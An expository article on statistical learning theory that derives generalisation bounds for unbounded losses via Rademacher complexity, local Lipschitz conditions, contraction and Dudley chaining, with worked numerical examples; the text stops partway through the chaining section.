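# Generalisation bounds for unbounded losses by Rademacher complexity and chaining, and where they are loose

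## Generalisation bounds and the problem with unbounded losses

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a predictor can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds are part of statistical learning theory, and much of the work on them builds on what Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971 about classification, where the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Later theorems cover far more general losses, but the textbook versions still assume that the loss never exceeds some number B. Squared error has no such limit when the data can be arbitrarily large, and neither does the logarithmic loss that statisticians use to fit probability models. Only one of the two halves of the standard proof needs the loss to be bounded, so the proof can be adapted to unbounded losses.

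### The gap, and why training spoils the simple bound

Take n data points z₁, …, zₙ, independent draws from one unknown distribution. A predictor has parameters θ from some set Θ, and ℓ(θ, z) is its loss on the point z. The population risk R is the expected loss on a new point, and the empirical risk R̂ is the average loss over the training points:

R(θ) = E ℓ(θ, z),  R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

The generalisation gap is R(θ) − R̂(θ). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the θ̂ in Θ with the lowest empirical risk. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) separates the gap from two other sources of error, neither of which a generalisation bound controls: the optimiser may not reach the minimum of R̂, and the class Θ may not contain a good predictor.

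For a single predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control. The n losses are independent, their average has mean R(θ), and if they lie in [0, B] then Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ B √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This fails for θ̂, because θ̂ depends on all n points and its losses on them are no longer independent draws with mean R(θ̂). For example, suppose the labels of ten data points are fair coin flips and the class holds 1,024 predictors that each guess at random, so each has risk 1/2. For a predictor chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.39 with probability 95%. But with probability 63%, at least one of the 1,024 gets all ten labels right, and ERM then picks such a predictor, whose gap is 0.5.

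The remedy is a uniform bound, one that holds for every predictor in the class at once and therefore also for whichever one comes out of training. It controls the largest gap, sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)], where "sup" is the supremum, the maximum or the value that the gaps approach. A uniform bound also shows how good ERM is. Write θ⋆ for the best predictor in the class and split the excess risk:

R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆) = [R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + [R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ⋆)] + [R̂(θ⋆) − R(θ⋆)].

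The difference R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ⋆) is never positive because θ̂ minimises R̂. The difference R̂(θ⋆) − R(θ⋆) averages to zero because θ⋆ does not depend on the sample. So the expected excess risk of ERM is at most the expected largest gap.

### Counting predictors, and covering numbers

With K predictors in the class, one can ask Hoeffding's inequality to hold for each of them with failure probability δ/K. The chance that any of the K statements fails is then at most δ (the union bound), and the price is a logarithm:

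sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] ≤ B √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For the 1,024 guessers this comes to 0.70, which correctly leaves room for the gap of 0.5.

A class with continuous parameters has infinitely many members, so K has to give way to something else. The covering number N(ε) of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover it, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. For the unit ball in d dimensions, volumes give both sides of

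(1/ε)ᵈ ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ.

On the left, one ball of radius ε fills only a fraction εᵈ of the unit ball. On the right, the unit ball contains points at least ε apart, with no room for another. Balls of radius ε around these points cover the unit ball, while balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. In 10 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the covering number therefore lies between 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹³. A union bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is between 23 and 30. This logarithm, the metric entropy, grows roughly like d ln(1/ε), linearly in the dimension.

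One can cover the parameters, or cover the loss functions themselves, taking as the distance between two functions the root-mean-square difference of their values on the sample. Either way the argument runs a union bound over the centres of the balls and adds an allowance for how much the loss can vary within a ball. A cover at one scale is wasteful, though. In lecture notes on bounded-norm logistic regression, Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, gets a bound from a single cover that is worse by a factor of about √(d ln n) than the one from the method described next. (Dudley's chaining method avoids much of this waste by combining covers at many scales.)

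### Rademacher complexity

Instead of counting functions, one can ask how well the class fits pure noise. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. For a class F of functions and a fixed sample S, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F; S) = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where E_σ averages over the signs only. The expected Rademacher complexity, Radₙ(F), is the average of Rad(F; S) over samples of size n. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class rich enough to reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1.

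Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the signs by imagining that the sample is split at random into a training half and a test half, and comparing a predictor's average loss on the two. The difference is (2/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ), where the sign σᵢ depends on which half zᵢ is in. The complexity is then essentially half the worst discrepancy that a random split produces.

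The link to the gap is an inequality known as symmetrisation. Write ℓ∘Θ for the class of functions z ↦ ℓ(θ, z). Then

E sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] ≤ 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ).

The proof begins with a "ghost sample", n further points z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, which exist only in the argument. Let R̂′ be the empirical risk on them. Since R(θ) is the expectation of R̂′(θ), the largest gap is a supremum of expectations, and this is never more than the expectation of the supremum (a maximiser that sees the ghost sample before choosing θ can only do better). Hence

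E sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] ≤ E sup_θ (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(θ, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(θ, zᵢ)].

Now swap zᵢ with z′ᵢ for some of the indices i. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expectation on the right stays the same, while the swapped terms change sign. This holds for every choice of swaps, hence also on average over random ones, and the right-hand side equals

E sup_θ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [ℓ(θ, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(θ, zᵢ)].

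Finally, we maximise the two sums separately, which cannot decrease the total. Since −σ has the same distribution as σ, each sum contributes Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ), which gives the factor of 2.

This step loses little. Berner and colleagues quote a matching lower bound, which states that the expected largest absolute gap is also at least the Rademacher complexity, up to constant factors and a term of order 1/√n. The constants depend on how the complexity is defined. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, put absolute values around the sum and use 2/n in place of 1/n, so their theorems include the factor 2 in the complexity itself.

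### The classical theorem, and where it uses the ceiling

Symmetrisation controls the average of the largest gap over all possible training samples. Anyone with one sample wants a statement about that sample, and for this the classical proof turns to the bounded-differences inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. Let f be a function of n independent variables, and suppose that replacing the i-th variable, whatever the values of the others, never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then for every t > 0

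P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ²).

The proof conditions on the variables one at a time and tracks the conditional mean of f. Conditioning on the i-th variable changes that mean by an amount that lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ, so the exponential moment of the change is at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8), and the n bounds multiply.

Apply this to the largest gap. If the loss lies in [0, B], replacing one data point changes R̂(θ) by at most B/n for every θ, so it changes the largest gap by at most B/n as well. The sum of the squares is B²/n. Together with symmetrisation this yields the classical theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every θ in Θ satisfies

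R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) + B √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson proved a version for losses in [0, 1] with a larger last term, √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), because they first subtract the loss of the zero prediction and then apply McDiarmid's inequality twice. The constants above are those in Bandeira and colleagues, who also give a form with the empirical complexity, which one can in principle compute from the data. This form multiplies the last term by 3 and has 2/δ in the logarithm. It also uses the upper bound on the loss again, to keep Rad(F; S) close to its mean.

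If B is infinite, so is every cᵢ, and McDiarmid's inequality gives only the trivial bound that a probability is at most 1. Symmetrisation does not need a finite B. Its steps exchange expectations and suprema, which, as Sutherland points out in a margin note, is valid when the expected size of the supremum is finite, and E sup_θ |ℓ(θ, z)| < ∞ is enough for this. A bounded loss meets this condition automatically, which may be why many presentations assume boundedness from the start. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) verifies symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the final theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, and its formal statements assume |f| ≤ b throughout, including the one that concerns only the expectation.

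Symmetrisation alone gives a good bound on average over training samples for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where the loss ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) is unbounded. For weights of norm at most W, Sutherland's argument bounds the expected excess risk of ERM by 2W √(E‖x‖²/n). With W = 1, standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions and a million data points, that is 0.0063. Without a concentration inequality, the obvious way to get a bound that holds for a single sample with probability at least 1 − δ is Markov's inequality, which multiplies the bound by 1/δ. At δ = 0.01 the bound becomes 0.63, hardly better than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the risk of a predictor that ignores its input. It is therefore worth looking for a concentration inequality that works for unbounded losses. Several replacements for McDiarmid's inequality let the constants cᵢ depend on the data, including those in *Concentration Inequalities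 for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives* (Birrell, 2025) and *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026).

### How heavy a tail

If the loss has no upper bound, some other condition has to keep very large losses rare. The usual conditions can be ordered from strictest to weakest, and a random variable that satisfies one also satisfies every weaker one.

| Tail | Condition on X | Example | Chance that the example exceeds 50 in size |
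|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | \|X\| ≤ B | uniform on [0, 1] | 0 |
| Sub-Gaussian | E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for all λ | standard Gaussian g | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |
| Sub-exponential | the same, but only for \|λ\| ≤ 1/b | g² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Finite p-th moment | E\|X\|ᵖ < ∞ | Pareto, P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The numbers s and b set the scale. The exponential moment E exp(λg²) equals 1/√(1 − 2λ) for λ < 1/2 and is infinite for λ ≥ 1/2, so g² is not sub-Gaussian. The Pareto variable in the last row is heavy-tailed in the sense that it has no finite exponential moment for any λ > 0, because only its moments of order below 3 are finite.

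Squared loss, (f(x) − y)², has heavier tails than the errors themselves. Gaussian errors give a sub-exponential loss, and errors with p finite moments give a loss with only p/2. Regression theory typically avoids this problem by assuming, as Berner and colleagues note in a footnote, that |y| and |f(x)| are both at most some constant c. This caps the loss at 4c², but Gaussian noise in the labels violates the assumption.

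Log loss is −ln f(z), where f(z) is the probability or density that the model assigns to the observed outcome z. It can be infinite even for a coin flip, because it grows without limit as the probability assigned to the observed side goes to zero. At probability 10⁻⁶, the loss is 13.8. If the class contains models that assign z probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, then sup_θ ℓ(θ, z) is infinite and symmetrisation fails too, so the class must be restricted. A milder case is a Gaussian density with unknown mean μ in a bounded set. Its log loss is ‖z − μ‖²/2 plus a constant. This is squared loss again, which is unbounded but integrable for data with finite variance. Birrell gives a further case, the training loss of diffusion models (generators that learn to remove noise from data), which is unbounded even for bounded data because training adds Gaussian noise.

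### A running example, and the cost of truncation

The later bounds are easier to judge against a regression problem that can be solved exactly. The input x is a standard Gaussian vector in d = 10 dimensions, the target is always y = 0, and the predictors are the linear functions ⟨θ, x⟩ with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1. The loss is ⟨θ, x⟩², and there are n = 1,000,000 training points.

The population risk is R(θ) = ‖θ‖². The empirical risk is θᵀΣ̂θ, where Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the sample covariance matrix, so the largest gap is 1 minus the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ (or zero, if that eigenvalue is above 1). ERM is trivial here because θ = 0 has zero loss on every data point, but the example is useful for testing the uniform bound, which can be compared with the true largest gap.

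For ‖θ‖ = 1 the loss has the distribution of g², which is sub-exponential. The largest loss on a point x over the whole class is ‖x‖². Its mean is finite (10), so symmetrisation applies, but McDiarmid's inequality does not, because ‖x‖² has no upper limit. In a million draws its largest value is typically about 48.

The traditional way out is to truncate. Replace the loss by min(ℓ, B), apply the classical theorem to that, and account separately for the part above B:

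R(θ) = E min(ℓ(θ, z), B) + E max(ℓ(θ, z) − B, 0).

Raising the ceiling B cuts off less of the risk but increases the deviation term B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). In the running example, at δ = 0.01 and for ‖θ‖ = 1, where the cut-off risk is largest, the two quantities are as follows.

| Ceiling B | Deviation term | Risk cut off | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0076 | 0.0451 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.0152 | 0.0029 | 0.018 |
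| 20 | 0.0303 | 0.00001 | 0.030 |

The best ceiling is close to 10. For one fixed θ of norm 1, the empirical risk has standard deviation √(2/n) = 0.0014, so the true 99% deviation is about 0.0033. Truncation followed by Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 0.018 as in the table, more than five times as much. This bound is loose because the inequality depends only on the range of the truncated loss, 10, even though most losses are near 1 or below.

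Heavier tails make the trade-off worse. If the loss has the Pareto tail t⁻³, the cut-off part shrinks only like B⁻², the best ceiling grows like n^(1/6), and the total falls like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Inequalities that use the variance as well as the range recover some of this difference. They still need an assumption about the tail, because the risk above B depends on the unknown distribution, and a sample with few points above B gives little information about it.

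## Local Lipschitz conditions on the loss

Truncation limits how large the loss can be. An alternative is to limit how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and to let this limit vary from one data point to another. Let d(θ₁, θ₂) be a distance on the parameter set Θ, and suppose that every data point z has a number L(z) such that, for all θ₁ and θ₂ in Θ,

|ℓ(θ₁, z) − ℓ(θ₂, z)| ≤ L(z) d(θ₁, θ₂).

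This is the local Lipschitz condition, where "local" refers to the data. At a given z, a single Lipschitz constant L(z) must hold across all of Θ, but L(z) may grow without limit as z grows, provided that E L(z)² is finite. Birrell bounds the Rademacher complexity under these assumptions, whereas earlier analyses of generative adversarial networks needed sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential tails.

The condition bounds the root-mean-square distance between two loss functions on the sample by d(θ₁, θ₂) times the root mean square of L(z₁), …, L(zₙ), which is why the second moment of L matters. A cover of the parameters at scale ε is therefore a cover of the losses at scale ε times that root mean square. If Θ has finite diameter D, the condition also gives |ℓ(θ, z)| ≤ |ℓ(θ₀, z)| + D L(z). The expectation E sup_θ |ℓ(θ, z)|, which must be finite for symmetrisation, is then finite if the loss at some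 θ₀ has finite mean.

Stochastic optimisation, where ERM is called sample average approximation, has used the condition for longer. Oliveira and Thompson (2017), in *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I*, call it standard and state it with L(z)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖^α on the right, for a power α between 0 and 1. Such a power of a distance is itself a distance, so this is still a Lipschitz condition, with a different distance. For example, the loss √|θ − z| has infinite slope at θ = z but satisfies the condition with L = 1 and d = √|θ₁ − θ₂|. The sequel, *Sample average approximation with heavier tails II* (2017), uses α = 1 and describes L(z) as heavy-tailed multiplicative noise.

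Much of learning theory instead assumes a single Lipschitz constant L for all data, which rules out Gaussian data when the loss is squared. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm and colleagues, 2021) takes a loss between 0 and B with k parameters of norm at most W, and bounds the gap by 44LW√(k/n) plus the deviation term of the classical theorem. The assumption is still common in work on regression. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (Balcan, Goyal and Sharma, 2025) uses a validation loss that is bounded and Lipschitz with one constant.

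### L for linear regression

For a linear predictor with squared loss, z is a pair (x, y) and ℓ(θ, z) = (⟨θ, x⟩ − y)². The difference of two squares factorises:

ℓ(θ₁, z) − ℓ(θ₂, z) = ⟨θ₁ − θ₂, x⟩ (⟨θ₁ + θ₂, x⟩ − 2y).

If θ₁ and θ₂ have norm at most 1, then |⟨θ₁ − θ₂, x⟩| is at most ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ‖x‖, and the bracket is at most 2‖x‖ + 2|y|. With the Euclidean distance on the parameters, this gives

L(z) = 2‖x‖(‖x‖ + |y|).

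No smaller value works, because the gradient of the loss reaches this length when θ is the unit vector along x or −x, whichever gives a prediction with the opposite sign to y.

Since L(z) ≥ 2‖x‖², E L² is finite only if ‖x‖ has a finite fourth moment, and finite fourth moments of ‖x‖ and y are sufficient. The risk needs only finite second moments. For example, if ‖x‖ has the Pareto tail t⁻³ and y = 0, every predictor has finite risk but E L² is infinite. If the tail is t⁻⁵ instead, E L² is finite even though ‖x‖ has no exponential moment. For absolute error and logistic loss, L(z) = ‖x‖, so E L² is finite if x has only finite second moments.

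In the running example y = 0, so L = 2‖x‖². The squared norm ‖x‖² has mean d and variance 2d, so E‖x‖⁴ = d² + 2d, and the root mean square of L is 2√(d² + 2d), which is about 21.9 for d = 10. No single constant covers the whole distribution, and covering a typical sample of a million points would require a constant of about 96, because the largest ‖x‖² in such a sample is about 48.

### The contraction lemma

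Textbook proofs usually remove the loss at an earlier stage, with Talagrand's contraction lemma. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be functions of one real variable, each with Lipschitz constant M. Then, for any class F of predictors,

E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ≤ M E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

If φᵢ(u) is the loss of the prediction u when the label is yᵢ, the result bounds the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the predictors. For logistic loss, M = 1. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) credits the result to a 1991 book by Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand. According to *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016), the book's version has absolute values around the sum and needs an extra factor of 2, and the simple proof of the version above is due to Meir and Zhang.

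Sutherland's proof handles one data point at a time. Averaging over σ₁ pairs a predictor f, chosen for σ₁ = +1, with a predictor f′, chosen for σ₁ = −1. The function φ₁ then appears only in the difference φ₁(f(x₁)) − φ₁(f′(x₁)), which is at most M|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Swapping f and f′ leaves the remaining terms unchanged, so dropping the absolute value does not change the supremum. The resulting bound is the original expression with M f(x₁) in place of φ₁(f(x₁)), and the same step works for the other points.

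The squared loss φᵢ(u) = (u − yᵢ)² has slope 2(u − yᵢ), so M = 4C if predictions and labels lie in [−C, C]. With Gaussian inputs there is no such C and no finite M. The lemma still applies to a given sample, where the predictions on xᵢ lie between −‖xᵢ‖ and ‖xᵢ‖, but then the largest point determines M for all the others. In the running example M is about 2√48 = 13.9. The linear predictors have complexity at most √(10/n) = 0.0032, so the lemma bounds the complexity of the losses by about 0.044.

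However, nothing in the proof forces the points to share a constant. With the constant 2‖xᵢ‖ for point i, the same argument gives

Rad(ℓ∘Θ; S) ≤ E_σ sup_θ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ 2‖xᵢ‖⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ ≤ (2/n) √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖⁴).

Averaged over samples, this is at most 2√(E‖x‖⁴/n), or 0.022 in the running example. Unbounded data therefore rule out only the version of the lemma with a single M. The version with one constant per point needs the same finite fourth moment as the local Lipschitz condition.

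This argument requires the loss to depend on θ only through one number, the prediction. Maurer proved a more general comparison for vectors. Suppose that |ℓ(θ₁, zᵢ) − ℓ(θ₂, zᵢ)| ≤ ‖φᵢ(θ₁) − φᵢ(θ₂)‖ for some vector-valued functions φᵢ. One can then replace each loss by the sum of the coordinates of φᵢ, each with its own random sign, which multiplies the bound by √2. With φᵢ(θ) = L(zᵢ)θ, Maurer's hypothesis is exactly the local Lipschitz condition for the Euclidean distance. On the unit ball, Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) is then at most √(2d/n) times the root mean square of L, or 0.098 in the running example. That is 4.5 times the 0.022 above, because Maurer's argument does not use the fact that the loss depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩. However, it applies to any loss with a finite E L². Dudley's chaining does not need Euclidean structure, so it also covers other distances on Θ.

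### Changing the parameters and changing the data

L(z) describes what happens when θ changes and z stays fixed. McDiarmid's inequality is about the opposite case, where someone replaces a data point and θ stays fixed. For unbounded losses, the corresponding condition is a function h such that, for every θ in Θ,

|ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ, z′)| ≤ h(z, z′).

Replacing z by z′ in the sample then changes the largest gap by at most h(z, z′)/n. Both conditions are often called "Lipschitz", but L controls the average of the largest gap over samples, while h controls how far the largest gap on one sample can be from that average.

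The running example satisfies both conditions. The loss on x lies between 0 and ‖x‖², and the loss on x′ between 0 and ‖x′‖², so h can be the larger of ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖². In general, neither condition implies the other. The 0–1 loss has h = 1 but no L, because it is discontinuous. The loss θz, with θ in [−1, 1] and z from the Pareto distribution with tail t⁻³, has L(z) = |z|, which has a finite second moment. But its smallest h is |z − z′|, which has no finite exponential moment, and Birrell's extension of McDiarmid's inequality requires one.

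Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, assume that the functions are Lipschitz in the data, with one constant for the whole class, and that the data have sub-exponential norm. Their regression result covers absolute error and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones), but not squared loss, whose slope in x is unbounded. For principal subspace analysis, which also has a squared loss, they avoid this problem by writing the loss as a linear function of the matrix xxᵀ. The same method works in the running example, since ⟨θ, x⟩² is linear in xxᵀ.

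### L for a ReLU network

A two-layer ReLU network computes f(x) = ⟨v, relu(Ux)⟩, where relu replaces the negative coordinates of a vector by zero. Its parameters θ are the matrix U and the vector v. Suppose that ‖U‖ ≤ B₁ and ‖v‖ ≤ B₂, where ‖U‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of all entries. To compare two networks f₁ and f₂, change one layer at a time:

f₁(x) − f₂(x) = ⟨v₁ − v₂, relu(U₁x)⟩ + ⟨v₂, relu(U₁x) − relu(U₂x)⟩.

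Relu never increases a length or a distance, so the change in v contributes at most B₁‖x‖ ‖v₁ − v₂‖, and the change in U at most B₂‖x‖ ‖U₁ − U₂‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most √(B₁² + B₂²) ‖x‖ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Squared loss multiplies this by |f₁(x) + f₂(x) − 2y|, which is at most 2(B₁B₂‖x‖ + |y|), so the network has

L(z) = 2√(B₁² + B₂²) ‖x‖ (B₁B₂‖x‖ + |y|).

With B₁ = B₂ = 1 this is √2 times the value for linear regression, and its root mean square on the data of the running example is 31. The number of hidden units does not appear in L, but it still affects the bound because more units mean more parameters and larger covering numbers.

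Depth has a stronger effect. In a network with K layers of norm at most R, a change in one layer passes through the K − 1 others, and the Lipschitz constant of the output is √K Rᴷ⁻¹‖x‖. Squared loss with y = 0 adds a factor of 2Rᴷ‖x‖. For ten layers with R = 2, L(z) is 3.3 million times ‖x‖². *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) quotes a bound with the same product of norms. If no weight changes by more than ε, the output of a network of width W changes by at most (W‖x‖∞ + 1) W K² Rᴷ⁻¹ ε, where ‖x‖∞ is the largest coordinate of x in absolute value.

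Both bounds on the output have the form a + b‖x‖, and Birrell remarks that many common architectures satisfy a local Lipschitz bound of the form L(z) = a + b‖z‖ when the parameter set is bounded. This holds for the network's output, but squared loss makes L quadratic in z, as in Birrell's calculation for diffusion models. L can grow faster with attention, the operation at the core of transformers, because attention averages the input tokens with weights that depend on products of tokens. For two scalar tokens s and −s with weights proportional to exp(q·s·xⱼ), the derivative of the average with respect to q is s³ at q = 0. Unless the tokens are normalised, L is then cubic and the condition requires sixth moments, even without squared loss.

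The factor Rᴷ⁻¹ depends on how we measure distance between parameters. Gonon and colleagues replace the weights by the products of weights along each path through the network, and measure the distance ‖Φ(θ₁) − Φ(θ₂)‖₁ between the vectors of these products. The output then has Lipschitz constant max(‖x‖∞, 1) at any depth, as long as corresponding weights in the two networks have the same sign. Their result covers skip connections and pooling but not attention. The difficulty is now in bounding the covering numbers of the set of path products, rather than L. Gonon and colleagues note that the generalisation bounds this gives directly are looser than earlier ones based on the norm of Φ(θ).

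### Removing an offset

Adding a term c(θ) that does not depend on z to the loss changes the population risk and the empirical risk by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. It is therefore enough for ℓ(θ, z) − c(θ) to satisfy the local Lipschitz condition. Birrell includes this offset to handle parameters that only shift the output, such as the bias of the last layer. If the objective is f(x) + b, setting c = b removes the bias, so b can be any real number.

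For squared loss, (f(x) + b − y)² expands to b² + 2b(f(x) − y) + (f(x) − y)². An offset can remove b² but not the cross term, so b still has to be bounded. An offset works better for a Gaussian model with unknown mean μ. Subtracting ‖μ‖²/2 from its log loss ‖z − μ‖²/2 gives L(z) = ‖z‖, whatever the size of μ. In the running example, subtracting the risk ‖θ‖² lowers the root mean square of L only from 21.9 to 20.1.

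### What the condition excludes

For linear regression over ‖θ‖ ≤ W, L(z) = 2‖x‖(W‖x‖ + |y|), which tends to infinity with W, so it gives no finite bound over the whole parameter space. Networks have a further problem with unbounded weights. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by λ > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged, so, as Gonon and colleagues point out, two parameter vectors can be arbitrarily far apart yet define the same function. If nobody fixed a norm limit before training, one can apply a high-probability bound at the radii 1, 2, 4, … and take a union bound over them, but L still grows with the radius.

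Log loss violates the Lipschitz condition near probability zero. For a coin with probability p of heads, the loss on heads is −ln p, with slope −1/p. If p stays between 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁶, the Lipschitz constant L is a million. Much of that size comes from the choice of parameter. In terms of the log-odds s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which has slope at most 1, and the same range of p becomes an interval of length 27.6. The product of L and the diameter, which sets the scale of the bound, falls from a million to 27.6, but it is still infinite if p can reach zero.

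Discontinuous losses violate the local Lipschitz condition. If a classifier predicts 1 when x > θ, two thresholds on either side of x can be arbitrarily close while their 0–1 losses differ by 1. Oliveira and Thompson exclude chance constraints, which limit the probability of an event, for the same reason. The 0–1 loss and the functions in chance constraints are bounded, so the classical theorem covers them. Boundedness and the local Lipschitz condition each allow some losses that the other rules out, so neither is weaker than the other.

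Steep losses are an intermediate case. Bianchini and colleagues consider a point mass falling to the ground, whose height is the unknown parameter. In a simulation with time step Δt, the predicted velocity has slope 1/Δt in this parameter, which is 200 for a step of 0.005 seconds and grows as the step shrinks. Their theorem uses the largest slope over all data. A local constant is smaller, because the prediction does not depend on the parameter when the mass stays above every candidate ground height during the step. If contact is possible for only 1% of the data points, the root mean square of the slope is 20.

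## Dudley's chaining method

Under the local Lipschitz condition, a cover of the parameters is also a cover of the losses. Chaining turns covering numbers into a bound on an expected supremum by combining covers at many scales. It comes from the study of Gaussian processes and does not involve a loss function, so we can state it for any set T with a distance d and a mean-zero random variable X_t for each t in T.

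### Sub-Gaussian processes and the maximal inequality

The family X_t is a sub-Gaussian process with respect to d if, for all s and t in T and every real λ,

E exp(λ(X_t − X_s)) ≤ exp(λ² d(s, t)² / 2).

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation d(s, t) satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with equality. The increment X_t − X_s therefore has tails no heavier than that Gaussian's, and it exceeds u·d(s, t) with probability at most exp(−u²/2). This is a probabilistic version of a Lipschitz condition. A large increment is unlikely for any given pair of points, but some increments may still be large when there are infinitely many pairs. The random-sign sum in the Rademacher complexity is sub-Gaussian even when the data are heavy-tailed, because the data stay fixed while the signs vary.

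For finitely many variables, the maximal inequality controls the largest. Suppose that X₁, …, X_N satisfy E exp(λXᵢ) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Then

E maxᵢ Xᵢ ≤ σ √(2 ln N).

To prove this, take λ > 0. Jensen's inequality moves the exponential inside the expectation, and the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials:

exp(λ E maxᵢ Xᵢ) ≤ E exp(λ maxᵢ Xᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ E exp(λXᵢ) ≤ N exp(λ²σ²/2).

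Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E maxᵢ Xᵢ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/σ.

The proof does not use independence. For independent standard Gaussians, the bound is nearly exact when N is large. *Fifty years ago, a theorem by Xavier Fernique* (2024) includes a proof that the ratio of the expected maximum to √(2 ln N) tends to 1 as N grows. For a million such variables, the bound is 5.26 and the expected maximum is about 4.9. For strongly dependent variables, the bound can be far too large. A million copies of one standard Gaussian variable have an expected maximum of 0, but the bound is still 5.26.

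### Covering the set once

Generalisation bounds involve averages over n data points. The increments of such an average are typically of size d(s, t)/√n but can reach d(s, t) in the worst case. We therefore assume that X_t is sub-Gaussian with respect to d/√n and that |X_t − X_s| ≤ d(s, t) always holds. An average with random signs has both properties if d is the root-mean-square distance on the sample.

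Let T be the unit ball in k dimensions with the Euclidean distance, and let X₀ = 0. Cover the ball with N(ε) balls of radius ε, and write π(t) for the centre nearest to t. Then

sup_t X_t ≤ max_c X_c + sup_t (X_t − X_π(t)),

where c runs over the centres. The maximum is over N(ε) variables with σ at most 1/√n, so the maximal inequality applies. The leftover is a supremum over infinitely many small increments, about which the maximal inequality gives no information, so we fall back on the worst case, ε. Together with the bound (1 + 2/ε)ᵏ on the covering number, this gives

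E sup_t X_t ≤ √(2k ln(1 + 2/ε) / n) + ε.

Nagler (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, derives the corresponding bound on the Rademacher complexity of functions with values in [−1, 1]. With ε = 1/√n, the bound is of order √(k ln n / n). In the running example, where the dimension k is 10 and the sample size n is 1,000,000, the best radius is about 0.0008 and the bound is 0.0133.

The logarithm comes from the number of centres needed to make the leftover small, which is roughly n^(k/2) for a leftover of 1/√n. The maximal inequality bounds the values at these centres as if they were unrelated, each with standard deviation up to 1/√n, even though neighbouring centres have almost the same value.

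A single cover is enough to remove the logarithm if X_t is linear in t. The difference X_t − X_π(t) is then the value of the process at the short vector t − π(t), so it is at most ε times the supremum. If S is the expected supremum, then S ≤ √(2k ln(1 + 2/ε)/n) + εS, and setting ε = 1/2 gives S ≤ 3.6√(k/n). Most losses are not linear in their parameters, and for those a single cover leaves the logarithm in the bound.

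### Linking covers at different scales

Chaining replaces the single fine cover with a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the last. Let D be the largest distance from a starting point t₀ to any point of T. For the unit ball with t₀ at the centre, D = 1. Let T₀ contain only t₀. For i = 1, 2, 3, …, let Tᵢ be a set of N(2⁻ⁱD) points of T such that the balls of radius 2⁻ⁱD around them cover T.

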